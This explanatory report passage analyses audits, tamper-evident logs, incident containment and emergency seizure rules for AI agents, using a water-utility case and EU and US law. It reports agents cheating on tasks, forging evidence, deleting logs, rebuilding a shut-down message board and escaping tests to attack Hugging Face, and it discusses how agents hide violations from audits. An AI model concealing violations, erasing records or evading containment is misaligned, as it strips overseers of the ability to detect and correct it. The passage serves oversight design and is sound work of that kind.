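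An agent gains little by hiding violations if audits are rare. With a penalty of 100 points and an audit in 1 run out of 100, perfect concealment saves the agent one point on average. If the provider audits half of all runs, concealment saves 50 points, so an agent that still breaks the rules will put much more effort into hiding the violation. Other agents will stop breaking the rules because the risk is too high. More audits can therefore reduce both the number of violations and the share of them that audits catch.

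Suppose that when audits cover 10 per cent of runs, 100 agents in 1,000 break the rules without hiding it, and the audits catch 10 of them. When audits cover 50 per cent, only 20 agents break the rules, but they hide it so well that an audit of their runs detects the violation only one time in ten, so the audits catch 1. The firm would probably report that violations had fallen by nine-tenths, and the official would say that the agents had learned to hide. Both would be partly right. The number caught cannot settle the argument, but a record that the agents could not change would, because an audit of that record would find every violation in the runs it covered.

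Gans and Holden find that even rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn beforehand which runs the provider will audit, and the penalty can be much larger than the loss of the task's reward. If a violation gains the agent 10 points, the penalty is 1,000 points and the evidence always survives, auditing slightly more than 1 run in 100 makes the violation a loss on average. If an audit finds surviving evidence only one time in ten, the provider must audit more than 1 run in 10. If the agent can erase all the evidence with effort worth less than 10 points, no audit frequency or penalty will deter it.

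In that last case the provider has to make erasing harder or the violation less attractive, for example by giving credit to an agent that stops and says the task cannot be done. Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board in July had never been solved by any of its models. Stopping earned nothing and the worst expected penalty was disqualification, so in the model an agent never did worse by cheating. Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the observed attempts to alter it. In their view the failures were the small penalty and a check whose form was fixed in advance, which gave agents a reason to learn about it.

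The location of the copy and the timing of the auditors' sampling matter more than how often they look. After the witnesses have signed each night's fingerprint, the state's examiners could draw lots to choose which nights to inspect. Neither the agent nor the firm would know the choice in time to prepare for it, and any later change to the records would show.

These predictions rest on assumptions. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* points out that the paper did not measure real agents or try any of its remedies in a company's network. The paper also assumes that the agent understands the odds and responds to the penalty, though Gans and Holden note that a penalty on paper need not change which action an AI agent prefers. The July incident fits the prediction that an expected check encourages concealment, but Gans and Holden wrote the model with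 the incident in mind, so the fit is weak evidence.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a separate model of the same incident, points out that OpenAI's agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist, so their forgeries achieved nothing. If OpenAI had carried out the check using a record the agents could reach, the same forgeries might have worked. The paper does not take this as an argument against auditing, but it does mean that a firm should move its records out of the agent's reach before announcing that it will start to rely on them.

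The paper also quotes Gans on honeytokens, false pieces of information that defenders plant so that any attempt to use them reveals an attack. A firm could similarly plant a decoy log that no honest program has any reason to touch. The log files that some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete in their own working environment served as decoys by accident. An attempt to tamper with a decoy is positive evidence that an agent tried to erase something, which a gap in the logs alone never provides. It would still not show that the agent succeeded anywhere else.

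### Comparing the designs

The table compares these designs with the sealed logs and attestation described earlier. The middle four columns cover different meanings of "the AI wiped the log" and show what an examiner could establish if the agent took full control of the server during the night. The last column is for the case where the operator's own staff wanted to falsify the record.

| Design | Entries deleted | Entries altered later | Entries false when written | Event never recorded | Forgery by the operator |
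|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | Missing numbers may show it, unless the agent renumbered the rest | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable | No protection |
| Sealed log with regular empty entries | Detectable for entries sealed before the takeover; contents lost | Detectable for entries sealed before the takeover | Not detectable | Detectable if the whole recorder stopped | No protection if the operator holds the first key |
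| Attestation | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable if the machine started with a different recording program | Weak, because staff can reach the hardware |
| Off-site copy held by the operator | Detectable, and contents survive, except for entries not yet sent | Detectable, except for entries not yet sent | Not detectable | Shows only that nothing arrived | No protection |
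| Off-site copy held by an outsider | As above | As above | Not detectable | As above | Later changes detectable; false entries sent from the start are not |
| Fingerprints signed by witnesses | Detectable after the next checkpoint; contents lost | Detectable after the next checkpoint | Not detectable | Shows only that the log did not grow | Later changes detectable, and two versions prevented; false entries from the start are not |
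| Counterparty record | Detectable for dealings with that party | Detectable for dealings with that party | Detectable for dealings with that party | Detectable for dealings with that party | Detectable, unless the counterparty is dishonest or has lost its record |

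## Deciding what to do while the evidence is incomplete

On the morning after the pumps failed, the state official was already asking for emergency control of the software firm's systems, though nobody had read the pump controllers' list. Somebody had to decide that day whether the agent would keep running and who would hold the passwords. The decision is easier if one separates reversible measures from irreversible ones.

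### Reversible and irreversible measures

The utility can take the pumps away from the agent and have its staff run them by hand. If the claim is false, the utility can restore the agent's account, having spent some money on overtime. The official can also return the firm's passwords, but by then customers may have left, state employees will have seen the firm's trade secrets, and without an earlier copy it will be hard to tell what those employees changed. Suspending people's rights is even harder to undo. For example, the US government eventually released the Japanese Americans it had confined, but it could not restore the years they had lost.

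Some measures that look cautious destroy evidence. AI Investigations warns in its guide to the first four hours that stopping an agent can erase the text it was working from. The guide therefore recommends first revoking the agent's credentials, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing it only as a last resort. It also advises against asking the agent at this stage why it acted, because the question would add new text to the session that the engineers want to preserve.

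| Measure | In the utility case | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and fingerprint the records | An outsider receives copies of the log, the settings and the controllers' list | Nothing |
| Revoke credentials | The agent loses its pump account and staff run the pumps | Restoring the account |
| Disconnect | The firm's server loses its network connection | Reconnecting it; other customers lose service meanwhile |
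| Suspend | The agent stops, but its session stays in memory or on disk | Resuming the session |
| Kill | The agent's process ends | The firm can start a new agent, but any unsaved session is gone |
| Transfer control | The official runs the firm's systems | Returning the passwords, which does not restore lost customers or secrets |

Responders should copy more than the disputed log. Losey lists agent identifiers, model versions, permissions, messages, commands and alerts, because raw records are hard to interpret without them. He would also record the responders' decisions and any analysis they did with AI.

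Repairing a system does not necessarily contain the agents that damaged it. Losey recounts that after OpenAI's agents caused an outage on 4 July 2026, the company rebuilt the package store the agents had been using, revoked credentials, fixed the flaw and cleared the message board. Testing resumed two days later. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board by another route, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

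### What a 17 per cent chance justifies

The gap in the firm's poorly kept log raised the probability of the official's claim from 5 to about 17 per cent. Suppose that if the claim is true, the agent will do further damage worth 100 units unless somebody stops it, and that if it is false there will be no further damage. Leaving the agent alone then costs 0.17 × 100 = 17 units on average. Containment that costs 5 units and prevents the damage is worth it. A seizure that prevents the same damage but costs 60 is not. In general, a measure that prevents the whole loss is worth taking, compared with doing nothing, when

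probability of the claim > cost of the measure ÷ possible loss

Containment is therefore justified only if the probability is above 5 per cent, and seizure only if it is above 60 per cent. The costs and the probabilities are both invented, and the cost of 60 for seizure has to include the harm done if the seizure was a mistake.

In a well-kept log, the same gap raised the probability to 81 per cent, which is above 60. The seizure still isn't the best choice, because containment would prevent the same damage for 5 units. The useful comparison is between a seizure and the measure that prevents the damage for the fewest units, though the official is likely to compare a seizure with doing nothing.

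Containment may not work for long, though. Suppose the utility can run the pumps by hand for only a week, and that after this only a seizure would prevent the damage. Suppose also that the engineers can read the controllers' list within the week and that it settles the matter. The utility then pays 5 units now, and the public pays 60 more only if the list confirms the claim:

5 + 0.17 × 60 = 15.2

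This is a quarter of the expected loss from an immediate seizure and slightly less than the expected loss from doing nothing. Even at 81 per cent, waiting for the list has an expected loss of 53.6 units, against 60 for an immediate seizure. Waiting has this advantage only if someone can obtain a record that would settle the claim, so the engineers should find out on the first morning how long the controllers keep their commands.

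### When the claimant stands to gain

The 17 per cent is based only on the gap, not on who is making the claim. In the earlier example, 230 of 1,000 failures had a gap, and the agent had caused 40 of those gaps. Suppose an engineer from another town, who has nothing to gain, examines all 230 and reports an erasure in 36 of the 40 true cases and, by mistake, in 19 of the other 190. Each of her reports then has a 36 in 55 chance of being right, or about 65 per cent, which is enough to justify a seizure under the simple rule.

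An official who would gain control of the firm might also report 36 of the true cases, but 152 of the false ones. A few of the false reports might be lies, but more would probably be honest mistakes that the official had no reason to check. The probability that such a report is true is 36 out of 188, or 19 per cent, so it adds almost nothing to the evidence from the gap.

Control of a pump agent would give nobody much power, but control of the most capable AI systems might. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. One danger the paper identifies is that a small group might get exclusive access to the most capable systems. An emergency order that takes those systems from a company and gives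 them to a few officials could create that situation, even if everyone who signed it was sincere. An erasure claim would be a convenient reason for such an order, because the log that could disprove it would be missing.

People can also create gaps deliberately for their own gain. Suppose that in 100 innocent failures where the log was intact, somebody who wants control of the firm, or wants it to lose a contract, deletes 40 minutes of entries. The agent would then have caused only 40 of 330 gaps, so a gap would mean a 12 per cent chance that the claim is true. A policy of handing over control whenever a log has a gap would encourage people to make gaps.

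It would also increase the expected harm from seizures. If one in ten seizures based on a false claim gives the system to someone who keeps it and does 300 units of harm, a seizure is worthwhile only when the claim is more than about 69 per cent likely to be true, instead of 60.

The firm has the opposite interest, so its denial calls for the same caution. A practical way to test the official's motives is to offer the measure in a form that doesn't benefit the official. For example, a court could appoint an engineer from a neighbouring utility to hold the passwords. An official who is worried only about the pumps should find that almost as good. Refusing the offer would not prove dishonesty, since the official might have good reasons to distrust that engineer, but the parties could then discuss those reasons.

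### Who should pay for a gap

Somebody has to pay the 5 units for containment before anyone knows whether the firm is at fault. American courts face a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit cannot produce its electronic records. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the governing federal rule and the drafting committee's explanation of the 2015 revision. The rule applies only if the party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit, lost it because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it from another source.

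The court then has two sets of powers. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing records. The judge must find that the party that lost the records intended to deprive the other side of them before presuming that they were unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, or ending the case in the other side's favour. Even then, the judge doesn't have to do any of these things.

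Some federal courts had previously allowed the unfavourable presumption when a party was negligent. The committee rejected this because negligence, even gross negligence, does not logically support the inference. The lost records might have helped the side that lost them. A careless firm loses favourable logs about as often as unfavourable ones, so the loss has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Deliberate destruction is stronger evidence, because somebody who destroys a log to keep it out of court probably knows what is in it.

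The rule probably wouldn't help the official much. The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, but the gap in the agent's log began fifteen minutes before the pumps failed, while the firm's staff were presumably asleep. The rule would cover a technician who deleted files the next morning. It doesn't apply if the program never recorded the entries, because then nothing was lost.

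The intent must also be a party's, and the agent is not a party. If it deleted the entries and nobody at the firm wanted it to, the presumption seems unavailable. The committee lists a "malign software attack" among the events that can be outside a party's control, but adds that courts may ask how far the party knew of the risk and protected against it. Losey argues that since the Hugging Face attack, the industry can no longer claim that nobody knew agents might escape a test and attack real systems. A firm that gave its agent permission to delete the agent's own log might now struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

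The presumption would help the utility win damages from the firm, but the official would still need to find out whether the agent stopped the pumps and whether an agent, rather than a technician, removed the entries.

The separation between what a gap proves and who pays for it does carry over. The firm chose how to keep the log, so it can fairly pay for running the pumps by hand and go without the agent's fees until it has an off-site copy. Neither measure depends on the erasure claim, and both would be just as fair if a full disk had caused the gap. They also give the firm a reason to keep better records without giving the official anything. The charge has to stay moderate, because an innocent firm will sometimes pay it and a rival could cause a gap on purpose. The committee's instruction to look first for a replacement also suits the utility case. If the controllers' list covers the missing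 40 minutes, much less harm remains to be cured.

A court also has a judge who gains nothing from the result, whereas in an emergency the same official may make the claim, decide whether it is true and receive control of the firm's systems. The official would then also hold the firm's records, including any that could refute the claim. Somebody outside both organisations should therefore copy and fingerprint those records before the transfer, and the official should answer for any gap that appears afterwards. According to the committee's note, government bodies can be parties too, and the War Department's burning of the original DeWitt report shows why the burden should fall on them as well. An operator that closes part of its records to investigators, as OpenAI did when it set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, should expect containment to last longer while that part remains closed.

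### What the law requires operators to keep

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules on records to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the water supply. If the invented town were in the EU, the software firm would probably count as the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the utility as the deployer, which uses it. The table also lists two American state laws, which cover only developers of the most advanced models.

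| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their life | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers do the same, and must suspend a system that they have reason to think presents a risk | The same dates |
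| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents within 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

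Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the later dates for Articles 12, 19 and 26 come from a July 2026 law, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2026 for incident reports. But the postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably won't have much practical effect before December 2027.

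None of these provisions requires a copy of the log outside the operator, and Articles 12 and 19 do not require a log that would reveal tampering. Article 19, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the deployer's duty has the same limit. In the utility case, the firm stores the log on its own machines, so the utility would have nothing to keep. If their contract gave the utility a live copy, both would have to keep their copies for six months.

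The contents of the log are also mostly up to the provider. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the log to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists required entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those entries include the start and end of each use and the names of the people who checked the result. For all other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and commands are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. Even a complete log from the pump agent might not show whether the night engineer knew she was meant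 to be watching.

The European Commission's *Article 73* protects some of the evidence. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. The article might not cover most incidents at the utility, because the Commission has proposed that operators of critical infrastructure report most incidents under their own sector's rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

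### Emergency measures with an end date

Article 73 also lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. An emergency order could work similarly. Officials would act on partial evidence, and the order would lapse on a set date unless records that neither the claimant nor the operator controlled had confirmed the claim by then.

In the utility case, an order might give a court-appointed engineer control of the firm's server for ten days. It would include the official's written statement of the claim and name the pump controllers' list and the internet provider's records as the evidence. To renew it, the official would have to show a judge a stop command from the agent in one of those records, and evidence that something had removed the matching entry from the agent's log. If the records were inconclusive or had expired, the order would end. Under the *AI Kill Switch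 Act*, by contrast, an order would stay in force if nobody answered the company's request for reconsideration.

The length of the period should depend on how long the records take to get. The utility can read its own controllers in an hour, while an internet provider may take weeks to answer a legal request. If the firm withholds a record, the order should stay in force until the firm hands it over, because otherwise the firm could wait for the order to expire. If the official withholds one, the order should end early. An official who makes a new version of the claim on the ninth day, such as the forged controllers' list, should have to apply for a new order on new evidence. Otherwise the official could keep postponing the end date.

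Some true claims will never be confirmed, particularly where an agent worked alone on one machine. With an end date, the transfer of control will then end even though the official was right. Containment should therefore be able to continue on other grounds. The utility can keep the agent off the pumps without proving an erasure, by refusing to reconnect an agent whose log has an unexplained gap until the firm has repaired the log.

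### An AI that uses the delay

The strongest reason for seizing the firm's systems at once is that a capable AI could use a week of waiting to do the damage, copy itself elsewhere or tamper with more records. The strength of this reason depends on how likely containment is to fail before the engineers finish checking. Suppose the agent causes the whole loss if containment fails and the claim is true. The table shows how large that loss must be for an immediate seizure, at 60 units, to cost less than waiting for the list.

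| Chance that containment of a dangerous agent fails within the week | Loss needed if the claim is 17% likely | Loss needed if the claim is 81% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2,700 units | About 140 units |
| 25% | About 1,100 units | About 92 units |
| 50% | About 590 units | About 76 units |
| 100% | About 320 units | About 68 units |

If the possible loss is 100 units and the claim has a 17 per cent chance of being true, an immediate seizure is not worthwhile even if containment is certain to fail. If a well-kept log has a gap and containment has a one-in-four chance of failing, the objection is right and the official should not wait. Always requiring confirmation first would therefore sometimes be wrong. But even an immediate seizure can have an end date, and someone other than the claimant can hold the controls.

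The table also shows how easily a claimant can get the desired answer by naming a larger loss. If the loss is put at 10,000 units, a seizure would be preferable to doing nothing even if the claim were only 1 per cent likely. The size of the loss therefore needs evidence too. The engineers can list what the pump agent's account could reach and check whether the pumps have a mechanical limit that no command can override. They can also test the containment, for instance by trying the revoked account and watching the server's network traffic from a separate machine.

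The calculation is biased towards the seizure because it assumes that the seizure always works. If the agent has already copied itself to machines elsewhere, changing who runs the firm won't stop it. The passwords to the firm's server are useful only while the agent depends on that server, and in that case disconnecting the server is usually faster than arranging a transfer of control.

Slow human reactions can matter more than the legal delay. When OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot, its run continued for hours after a person started reviewing the alert. The utility can avoid this by letting the engineer on duty cut off the agent's access without asking anyone.
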